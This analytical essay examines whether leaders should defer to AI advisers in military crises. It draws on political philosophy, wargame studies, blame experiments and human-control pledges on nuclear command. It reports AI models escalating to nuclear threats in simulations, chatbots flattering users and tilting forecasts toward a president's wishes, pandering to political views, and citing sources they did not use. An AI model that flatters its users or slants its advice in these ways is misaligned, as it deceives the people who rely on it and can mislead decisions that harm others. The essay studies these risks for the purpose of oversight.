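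The models made nuclear threats or signals in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and strategic nuclear threats in 76%, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. The article's first sentence gives 95% as the rate of nuclear strikes, which its own figures contradict. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79%. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in 14%, which would be two of the fourteen times it played a side. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Payne also found that threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance.

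These results are alarming, but they are weaker evidence about AI advisers than they seem. Only models played, so nobody knows how often people would have made threats in the same game. Every game ended with a winner, which may have rewarded aggression. The models played the leaders themselves rather than advising a leader who might be more cautious. Their developers have since released much stronger models.

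The effect of deadlines is more worrying for Raz's test. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, because it was passive until it faced defeat by a deadline and then escalated sharply. Claude won every open-ended game but 33% of those with a time limit. An agency that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have judged it restrained, but its advice to the president in a crisis with a deadline would have been very different. A good record therefore supports deference only under conditions like those in which the system was tested.

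An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did include people. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, played through a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated the players in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them in this way on 8. Both models are long out of date. Even a perfect match would not have shown that their advice was good, because nobody knows the right response to an imaginary crisis.

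The study's more lasting value is its test of whether a system serves the leader's own reasons, as the dependence thesis requires. Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without three priorities from the president: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation with China. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels about 17 more times per 100 games, and GPT-4 was less likely to hold fire. The models may have given proper weight to the first priority, or they may have misinterpreted the third. Their responses also barely changed whether the players they simulated were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". Current models follow instructions far better, but a government should still check that changing the leader's priorities changes the advice in the right direction.

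### Is it a launch, and should we answer it?

Deference can be justified on one question in a crisis but not on another. Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat at a foreign missile field, and software classifies it as a missile launch. Countries launch more than 200 rockets into orbit each year and test many missiles, so the developers can check the software against hundreds of known launches, as well as forest fires and reflections that resemble launches. Suppose the software misclassifies one event in 1,000 and a trained crew misclassifies one in 100.

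A president should believe the software when it does better than human judgment on a question that has a definite answer, and nothing of value is lost if the president doesn't work out that answer personally. Officers can study the software's record in peacetime, so the president can know that it does better even though nobody can trace its calculations. A new system would not qualify because it has no such record. Stanislav Petrov was therefore right not to defer to the Soviet satellite warning system in 1983, when it was still new.

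Leaders cannot legitimately defer to the software on whether a launch is an attack. In 1995 Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket, and the danger arose because they thought it might be a nuclear missile. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so no system has a record of recognising such an attack.

The president must then decide whether to answer. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real. Launching at a false alarm starts a nuclear war, with a loss of *L*. Waiting during a real attack sacrifices the land-based missiles, with a loss of *W*, while the submarines survive. On these terms, launching is better only if

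pW > (1 − p)L, or p/(1 − p) > L/W.

If *p* is 95%, the left side of the second inequality is 19. A president would then launch if they thought a mistaken nuclear war was ten times as bad as losing the missiles. If they thought it was a hundred times as bad, they would wait unless *p* rose above 99%. Good sensors can help estimate *p*, but no record of past rockets can determine *L*/*W*, which is a moral judgement about millions of lives. The formula also leaves out whether it could ever be right to kill the people of a city in return.

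A frightened president with six minutes to decide is a poor judge of *L*/*W* too, as a defender of the system could reply. But the president can make that judgment in advance, for instance by resolving never to launch on warning alone, so that neither panic nor the software determines the decision.

### Objections to the theory

Some philosophers think that better decisions can never establish authority. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that they are "reasons of the wrong kind". If someone offers you a large sum to believe that the earth is flat, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, a saver who would gain by obeying a financial expert has a reason to do what she says, but this gives her no right to his obedience. Darwall thinks real authority makes people accountable to one another for complying.

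His objection is strong against a machine that gives orders but much weaker against one that provides information, because accuracy is the right kind of reason for believing someone. The objection still applies when an office moves from "the system is usually right" to "you must justify departing from it", because accuracy alone cannot support that duty.

Placani doubts that people can know when Raz's conditions hold. She argues that good results may justify only *acting as if* an authority were legitimate, without believing that it is. A president short of time might sensibly act on an AI system's assessment without believing that the system has legitimate authority. She also argues that people may have no common scale for comparing better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves. If a system would improve a cabinet's choices by five percentage points, nothing in Raz's theory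 determines whether that is enough to justify deferring to it. Her third argument is that "acting better" is often too vague for anyone to judge whether an authority has improved matters.

The third argument matters most in a crisis. Historians still disagree about how much of the peaceful outcome of the Cuban missile crisis came from Kennedy's judgement and how much from luck, so it would be hard to say whether an adviser had improved on him. But none of these problems is serious for a launch detector, because people can count its errors. Placani's doubts are strongest on the questions where deference already had the least support.

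Kirby also points out that parts of Raz's work require people to believe that an authority meets Raz's conditions, while other parts seem to require only that it does. The commanders in the case of the Chinese ship apparently did not know that the conclusion they followed came from a chatbot, so they had no belief about the chatbot. If belief is necessary, their deference could not have been legitimate even if the chatbot had been excellent. Kirby argues that only the version of the theory that requires belief preserves what Raz called self-reliance, in which people use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. On that version, a leader needs to decide whether to follow an AI, and cannot do so if its assessment is unlabelled.

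### Exclusion or habit

Quigley accepts much of Raz's theory but rejects the idea that authority excludes a person's own reasons. He imagines a government that divides a country into districts during a pandemic and bans travel between them. One resident knows they could easily help a sick relative who lives a few streets away, just across a boundary, and is not getting proper care. Quigley calls this accidental expertise, because the resident knows something the rule could not take into account, even though they are not an expert on pandemics.

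Quigley argues that on Raz's view, the person should not act on this information if the government is generally the better judge. Yet to find out whether the government has authority in this case, they have to weigh the reasons that authority requires them to exclude. Quigley would replace exclusion with a *habit* of obedience, in which people normally obey without deliberating but stop and think when they notice certain warning signs.

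A president may also have accidental expertise, for example if the Chinese leader hinted in a private call that he wanted a way out. Unlike a law, an AI system can take new information into account, so the president could type it in. But the call may be too secret to enter, and the leader's tone may be hard to describe. If the system is too opaque for the president to tell which reports it has already used, the president also cannot know which reasons to leave out. Ignoring the call may waste the best evidence available, but adjusting the advice for a navy report that the system has already used would count that report twice.

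Deferring by habit therefore looks better than deferring by rule for analysts and warning crews, who use the same system every day and can learn when it goes wrong. Even they need some protection against automation bias, which could make them miss signs of an error. Habit works less well for presidents, because it comes from repetition and few of them face more than a handful of grave crises. They would do better to treat the system's answer as one strong piece of evidence than to defer to it by rule or by habit.

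### Power and political wisdom

Raz's conditions concern one person following one authority, so they can miss what happens when many people follow the same authority. Lazar measures power partly by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people are subject to it. In his example, someone who could shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent would have little power over any one voter but could decide the election.

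Alliances could have the same problem. Suppose ten allied leaders consult the same model about the blockade, and each has good grounds to trust it on the questions they ask. If the model is slightly biased toward recommending escorts, the bias might hardly affect any one leader, but it would push all ten in the same direction. The one leader who would otherwise have objected might then not do so. The company that trained the model would have gained influence over a war even though every leader acted reasonably.

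Renic worries more about what reliance on AI does to leaders' thinking. He starts from the just war tradition, under which a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Someone must define success before a system can estimate its probability. For Ukraine, it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Renic also doubts that past wars are good comparisons, because their aims differed so much and because morale and luck are hard to measure.

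Renic's historical examples show how leaders can get a correct estimate but have asked the wrong question. A good system would surely have predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011, but it might not have predicted the collapse of the Libyan state afterwards unless someone had asked. In Vietnam, American officials relied on body counts and other statistics but neglected the country's history and culture. Renic fears that AI will encourage leaders to treat war as an engineering problem and stop asking what a just peace would be.

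The Vietnam example also weakens his case against AI, since officials made that mistake without it. A president could use an AI system to guard against the mistake by asking for separate estimates of the chance of military victory, the chance of a stable government five years later, and the number of civilians who would die. Renic has no direct evidence that AI makes leaders less reflective, so his warning is a reasonable but untested prediction. It is most convincing when a leader receives a single number without the definition of success behind it.

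### Deciding for other people

The independence condition protects people's choices about their own lives, but a president deciding whether to go to war is choosing for others. The president's wish to decide personally therefore counts for little. It matters more that citizens chose this person to decide and can vote the person out. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities. Citizens can have reason to accept an elected government's decision even when a wise stranger would have made a better one, and wisdom alone does not give the stranger a right to govern them.

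Voters know that presidents rely on experts, and they accept that a president trusts the navy about tides. They also have a strong interest in staying alive, so if following an AI system cut the chance that a blockade led to war from 10% to 5%, many of them would surely want the president to follow it. Evidence of such an effect would be a strong argument for deferring to the system, but nobody can provide it at present, so the president has no proven benefit to offer citizens in return for the judgement they voted for. Better evidence could make deferring legitimate, and so could open consent. A president cannot claim that voters agreed to a system hidden from them, but a legislature could authorise a particular use of AI after a public debate.

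What voters could reasonably agree to depends on what the system is choosing. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and lets the car choose the route. This resembles Raz's financial expert, whose advice about the best fund applies only if the man wants one. Ranking responses to a blockade is harder to classify, because the system cannot rank escorts above sanctions without assuming how much risk of war is acceptable to protect Taiwan's food supply. If the president has stated that beforehand, the system is mostly choosing the means. Otherwise, the system or whoever configured it has also chosen part of the goal.

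## Why leaders embrace or resist AI advice

Leaders consider their own careers as well as the accuracy of AI advice. A president weighing an AI system's advice on the Taiwan blockade, for example, will also think about the next election and rivals in the party. These concerns affect how useful the advice is, because a leader who wants something to blame will use it differently from one who wants to find out what is true.

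### Someone else to blame

Leaders blamed their advisers long before they had computers. In December 2008 President Bush told ABC News that the biggest regret of his presidency was the intelligence failure in Iraq, attributing the war's false premise to the intelligence agencies. President Kennedy instead accepted responsibility in public in April 1961, after a CIA-trained force of Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs. His approval rating in Gallup's polls rose to 83%. He also replaced the CIA's director within the year.

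An AI assessment can seem to protect a leader from blame better than a human one because it often comes with a number. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who frees a defendant despite a high computed risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics will point to the score, so the judge is safer following it. A president could reason the same way. If a system gives sanctions a 70% chance of ending the blockade, the president can cite that estimate if they fail, but the opposition will cite it if the president orders escorts instead and they lead to a battle.

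Some officials seem to follow an algorithm's advice partly because they expect to be blamed less if they do. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently in borderline cases. Albright suspects that the judges expected the recommendation to absorb part of the blame.

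Ozer and colleagues tested whether following an algorithm's advice protects a decision-maker from public blame. They told nearly 2,800 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone, followed advice or rejected it, and the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Compared with judges who decided alone, those who followed the algorithm received more blame, by about 9% of the scale, and those who rejected it also received more, by about 6%. Respondents blamed the algorithm too, but that did not reduce the judge's share. The source of the advice made no significant difference, and none of the variations affected whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second study with a new sample, the small increases in blame were not significant.

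The second study found some evidence that people blamed the judge more if they thought the judge had given up personal judgement. People who trusted experts more also tended to be harsher on a judge who rejected the algorithm. On average, though, AI advice neither reduced nor increased the blame officials received. A drunk-driving case differs greatly from a war, where party loyalty influences blame and the leader controls much of what the public learns. Still, these results should discourage a president who hopes to avoid blame by following an AI system. They may not change behaviour much, since judges who expect the algorithm to protect them from blame will follow it whether or not voters would forgive them.

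Leaders may be more afraid of having ignored a correct warning. On 6 August 2001 the CIA gave President George W. Bush a daily brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It gave no date or specific plan for an attack, but his critics cited it for years after 11 September. An AI system that reads all the available intelligence will produce many more such warnings, each recorded with a date and a probability.

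Suppose ignoring a correct warning does the country 90 units of harm, and acting on a false one does 10. The country does best if the president acts whenever a warning has more than a 10% chance of being correct. If the president also counts the disgrace of overruling a correct warning as another 90 units, the president will act on any warning with more than about a 5% chance of being correct, which is dangerous when acting means striking first.

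Proportionate blame for acting on false warnings would bring the threshold back to 10%. Iraq shows such blame exists, but false warnings are often harder to expose. If a president acts and no attack comes, supporters can say the action prevented it.

### A reason that looks neutral

Leaders can also use AI to defend a choice they have already made, as President Lee did when he published an answer from Gemini that supported him. Critics call this "technowashing", the use of a computer's apparent objectivity to make a discretionary choice look like a technical one.

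Leaders can easily get AI advice that supports what they already think. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes tests in which researchers asked language models which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and mentioned which German politician the answer was for. In one example, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based one. In other cases the answer did not reverse, or the chatbot pointed out that the user was asking it to support a particular view. The tests were too small to show how often reversals happen. Reversals are worrying mainly because they can happen without anyone intending them, since some official guidance tells civil servants to include this kind of context in their prompts.

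Bryson thinks leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She warns that a chatbot may cite a source it didn't use to produce its answer.

A leader who distrusts the intelligence agencies or the foreign ministry may want AI in order to rely on them less. According to *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, 2025), advisers influence crises by offering counsel, controlling agendas and applying political pressure. An AI system can offer counsel and control agendas, but it cannot apply pressure by resigning in protest, as US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance did in 1980 over President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran by force. Some presidents would welcome an adviser that cannot resign, although the prospect of a resignation is one of the few things that can make a determined president listen.

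Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limits constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power and that AI removes those limits. One such limit is that a president who wants analysis needs officials willing to write it. AI makes the president less dependent on those officials, but the secret reports it reads still come from the agencies the president distrusts.

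Officials have their own reasons to resist AI advice. *Informing the Leader*, a study of 5,400 texts from American crises in the Cold War, found that an adviser's position affected what information they gave the president and how much uncertainty they conveyed, though not which policies they promoted. Some advisers concentrated on an adversary's military strength, and others on its politics, which are harder to assess. A secretary of state whose influence comes from knowing Chinese politics will lose some of that influence if the president asks a chatbot instead. The secretary may therefore object out of self-interest, but could still be right that the chatbot misses something.

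### The cost of being seen with a chatbot

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible use of a chatbot, but the reaction was hostile. An editorial in *Aftonbladet* accused him of falling for the oligarchs' "AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." His spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots.

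Dignum's remark expresses the fear of looking replaceable. If a prime minister consults a chatbot that any voter can use for free, voters may ask why they need the prime minister. Failures are also harder to explain after following AI advice. A president who loses ships after following the navy's plan can have the admirals explain the plan to Congress, but a president who followed an opaque AI ranking can only say that the system ranked escorts first.

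Polls suggest that the public is more willing to let AI advise leaders than replace them. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing decisions to it. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults, published in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. A president would probably offend few voters by reading an AI assessment, but would take a serious risk by appearing to obey one.

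An older poll, conducted by IE University in 2021 and cited in Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, found more enthusiasm for AI rule. In it, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. The poll predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had much experience of such systems, and some may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than trust in AI.

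Opponents can make it politically harder for leaders to use AI by attacking the system. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a strong warning that a chatbot was politically biased lowered support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by a small amount (0.24 standard deviations). Raskin and Garcia attacked Grok this way in their letter to Trump, calling it a "Musk-designed, Hitler-friendly chatbot", according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). They also asked for a closed-door briefing on the White House's use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

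Because these drawbacks come from being seen to use AI, they encourage leaders to consult it quietly. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements can be true only if a minister's thinking about his work counts as private. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had given ChatGPT, but the government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

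Leaders who are confident in their own judgement may still welcome AI advice if it agrees with them. Trump told *The Washington Post* in 2018 that "my gut tells me more sometimes than anybody else's brain" can, yet he reportedly spent hours with Grok and was impressed. Grok's answer about Maduro gave him little reason to hesitate.

### Advice that pleases its user

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user *sycophancy*. One cause is training on people's ratings, since people often rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In its experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal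 conflict and less willing to repair it. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots also accommodated simulated users' political views, and did so most when those views were extreme.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how an AI's flattery affects the person it advises. The AI has more information than the user about a fact that matters for the user's decision. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user believes they are, so it tilts its messages towards what the user would like to be true. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake flattery for information. Sophisticated users expect and discount it, but they still learn less because the messages depend less on the facts.

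A hypothetical example shows how a president could know all about the tilt and still lose information. The president hopes that escorts will make China back down. The true chance that they will is either 20% or 60%, each equally likely beforehand, and escorts are worth the risk only if the chance is above 50%. Any system's estimate varies by up to 10 points either way, depending on how staff word the question.

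| True chance that China backs down | Reports from an accurate system | Reports from a pleasing system |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10–30% | 55–75% |
| 60% | 50–70% | 65–85% |

The accurate system's reports for the two cases never overlap, so the president can always tell which case is true. The pleasing system adds 45 points on average to the bad news and 15 to the good. If it added 15 to both, the president could subtract 15 and lose no information. But because it adds more to the bad news, reports between 65% and 75% could come from either case.

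If every value within each range is equally likely, half of all reports fall in that overlap. For those reports, a president who knows exactly how flattery shifts the system's figures is left with the original average of 40% and keeps the escorts in port, missing half the cases in which escorts were the right choice. A president who takes the figures literally does worse, sending escorts every time because every report is above 50%.

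Egorov and Sonin also found that better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. Greater sophistication can help users interpret messages but also make the messages worse, so warning a president about flattery is not a complete remedy. The distortion does the most damage when a person's preferences and beliefs diverge. A president who wants escorts to work but suspects they will not is in this position and most needs an honest answer.

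The model concerns individuals in general, but a head of government differs from most of them. A president's wishes are public, so a system may have picked them up from speeches and news reports even if nobody types them in. Presidents also seldom type the questions themselves. Staff may word a question to suit the president and pass on the most welcome of several answers, adding their own bias to the system's. And when a president is misled, other people suffer most of the harm.

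However, a president has the staff to test for flattery. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how far an AI's advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. In the blockade, an official could give the AI the same reports for two imaginary presidents, one who favours escorts and one who dreads them, and then vary what each expects China to do. If the forecast of China's response shifts to match the imaginary president's wishes, the real president should discount it heavily.

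In November 2026, Yarhi-Milo warned that AI may present leaders' own assumptions to them as objective analysis, which is the risk for the literal-minded president in this example. Her earlier research suggests which assumptions are most at risk. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she argued that leaders judge an enemy's intentions largely from personal impressions and existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military capabilities. A president who tells an AI system that the Chinese leader sounded conciliatory on the phone may get that impression back with a probability attached, and then treat the probability as independent evidence.

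*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. A moderately sycophantic AI made participants' choices less polarised on average, even though sycophancy itself increased polarisation. The proposed explanation is that the AI raised considerations people had neglected, and these outweighed the flattery. Only 6 of 249 experts had predicted this combination. Participants also became more certain, which suggests they found the conversation informative. A president may gain less than they did, because advisers have usually raised the main objections already, but a somewhat flattering system could still be better than none.

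A flattered president keeps real authority over the choice. The president alone chose the escorts, and the system would have ranked sanctions first if the president had wanted them. But the president loses the benefit of advice, acting on an old opinion while believing that an expert confirmed it. President Brandt had the opposite problem, because the system's ranking determined the choice. The same software could probably cause both problems in one evening, by echoing a president's stated view on whether to confront China and supplying its own estimate of how long Taiwan's gas will last.

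### A memo on Iran in four minutes

Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, wondered what an AI adviser would have told Trump before the attack on Iran. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for a memo from the national security adviser on joining Israel in an attack that would begin by killing the supreme leader. He limited Claude to public material available by 26 February 2026, two days before the war began.

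Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It gave rapid political collapse in Iran a probability of 10–15%, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate with hardliners in charge 35–45%. The fourth scenario was a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, which de Waal read as having almost no chance. The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before the military situation was clear, and that the United States and Israel would disagree about targets and how to end the war.

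The exercise is weak evidence of foresight, though much of the memo looks good in hindsight. De Waal ran it after the war had started. He confirmed that the memo's sources all dated from 26 February or earlier, but any later news the model had picked up could still have affected which of those sources it stressed. Analysts had also warned for decades that Iran might close the strait if attacked. De Waal asked for risks and retaliation, so a gloomy memo was likely. A better test would have been to request a second memo for a president eager to attack and compare the probabilities in the two.

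De Waal does not know what advice Trump received or whether he heeded it, so the exercise is more useful for showing how leaders may be blamed. A critic can get such a memo in four minutes, just as a president can, so leaders who go to war can now expect opponents to publish what a chatbot would have said beforehand. Leaders who never consulted one will have to explain why, and any who ignored its answer will have left a record of the advice.

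### Elected leaders and dictators

In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice. Using chatbots embarrassed Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, whereas the Emirati government advertised its system as a mark of progress. One difference is that the Emirates' rulers cannot be voted out, so they have less to fear from looking replaceable.

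The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies whose ruling families share power. In a personal dictatorship, by contrast, one leader controls appointments, the security services and policy, and no party or family can restrain him. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that such leaders are unusually likely to start conflicts and to lose them, yet are less likely than other leaders to lose office after a defeat. They therefore have less need for an AI system as political cover, especially since they can blame and dismiss a general.

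A dictator has more to gain from honest advice than a democratic leader does, because his officials are afraid to give it. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin rebuked his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, on television for fumbling an answer about Ukraine's breakaway regions. An AI system could in principle deliver the bad news that officials withhold.

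An autocrat's AI model reads reports written by frightened officials, and frightened engineers adjust its answers. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warned in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could reinforce an autocrat's mistaken beliefs in this way. A dictator could instead consult a foreign model in private, but would then have to worry about who built it. Democratic leaders also promote loyalists and dislike bad news, but they have the advantage that others can ask the same model the same question and publish a different answer, as Na Kyung-won did in South Korea.

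A crisis strengthens several of the reasons to use AI. When the stakes are higher, a leader who ignores a warning is harder to forgive, and secrecy hides the use of a chatbot from voters, at least until investigators obtain the records. Leaders also have less time to learn the subject, and in Egorov and Sonin's model, less-informed people receive more biased advice. Leaders are also more eager to look decisive in a crisis, but this gives them more reason to hide AI advice than to refuse it.

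The desire for political cover may matter less at first, since the public often rallies behind a leader early in a crisis and can take years to assign blame. The commission that called the intelligence on Iraqi weapons "dead wrong" reported in March 2005, almost five months after American voters re-elected Bush.

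## What promises of human control guarantee

Most voters want a human to make the final decision on lethal force, so leaders give up very little by promising this. Governments have made several such promises since 2022, mainly about nuclear weapons. The promises sound alike but differ in strength. Some barely protect a leader's right to decide, and few cover the analysis the leader acts on.

### Nuclear weapons

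Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. On military AI in general, the leaders agreed only to weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", which doesn't prohibit any specific use.

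The nuclear promise covers only the decision to use the weapons. It rules out a computer that launches them by itself, but it does not specify which human must decide. The Soviet Dead Hand system would arguably have complied, although it would have passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. The promise also does not cover the warnings and estimates on which whoever decides relies. President Brandt could order a nuclear strike because an AI system ranked it first, with nobody able to explain why, and still keep the promise.

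American law more firmly protects the president's right to decide. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's consent. In its defence policy act for the 2025 financial year, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle requires people to carry out a launch order, but Congress did not require anyone to check the assessments that reach the president beforehand. The declaration is also only a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

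The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysis the president receives. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that Britain, France and the United States used nearly the same words in a UN working paper that year. The State Department then put them in the first draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Even the wider wording is loose, because a colonel could satisfy it by spending a minute forwarding an AI summary without checking it.

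Shanahan also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Brandt already has authority and accountability but no way to judge the system's ranking, and Cotton's assurance would not provide one.

### The promises of 2026

When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Chinese side used the phrase "always under human control", according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments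 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

A communication channel with a rival government might give a leader some real control, though it doesn't change the leader's legal right to decide. If software reports that Chinese missile crews are preparing to fire, a president could ask Beijing about it. Beijing might lie, but its answer would at least come from a source other than the software.

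Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met again in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", he said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version covers almost everything an army does, but the second might not cover boarding a single cargo ship.

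"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since a person can take part in a decision without making it. Taken literally, Bessent's words describe AI making the decisions and humans joining in, which is nearly the reverse of the Lima statement. He was speaking on television, so his exact wording may not mean much. But as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out, neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Until they do, the understanding only weakly protects even the right to decide.

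In late 2025 a large majority in the UN General Assembly backed a non-binding resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which covers warning systems as well as launch orders. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham proposes four guardrails:

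- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham mainly worries about AI that improves itself without human direction. Brandt faces a different problem, because the system that ranked escorts first may be working exactly as its makers intended. Still, the first guardrail comes closer to real control than the nuclear promises do, since people must be able to recognise an error before they can usefully step in. Burnham does not specify who must recognise it, and it seems a developer or regulator would satisfy him as well as a prime minister would. The compact is also only a proposal. Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law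 at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Long before the launch order

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who oversaw Project Maven, thinks the agreement on keeping humans in charge of a launch has drawn attention away from a harder problem. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. Biden and Xi's promise covers making the decision, and Congress's covers carrying it out. Neither covers planning or monitoring, which determine much of what the president knows and which options are ready.

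In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered indirect use "all but certain" because so many other systems feed into nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that are formally part of nuclear command. AI in intelligence software or in a tool for conventional war can shape what nuclear commanders believe without their knowing that AI contributed. Staff may use a language model for routine work, and its output may end up in an assessment that nuclear planners read. AI agents that work across several networks may also act in ways nobody foresaw.

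Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Suppose one model identifies ships, a second summarises the reports, a third estimates Beijing's intentions and a fourth forecasts its response. If each model is wrong 3% of the time and their errors are independent, about 11.5% of assessments would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97⁴). An office that tested the models separately would measure only the 3% error rate of each.

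Shanahan argues from experience and gives no case in which AI misled a nuclear decision-maker. He also judged language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for this kind of analysis, and they have improved a great deal since. But staff are more likely to use better models, and the results may still go unlabeled. The false report about the Chinese ship reached commanders in much the way he describes, although the operation was not nuclear.

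One proposal is for leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. Such disclosure could soon become uninformative, because once almost every assessment carries the label, it no longer distinguishes one from another. A useful label would have to specify what the AI did, since leaders would need to ask very different questions if software estimated the chance of attack than if it translated the intercepts.

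### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued for years that a human's presence is not enough to ensure human control. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals does not really control the weapon. Many governments adopted the phrase but did not agree on what made control meaningful.

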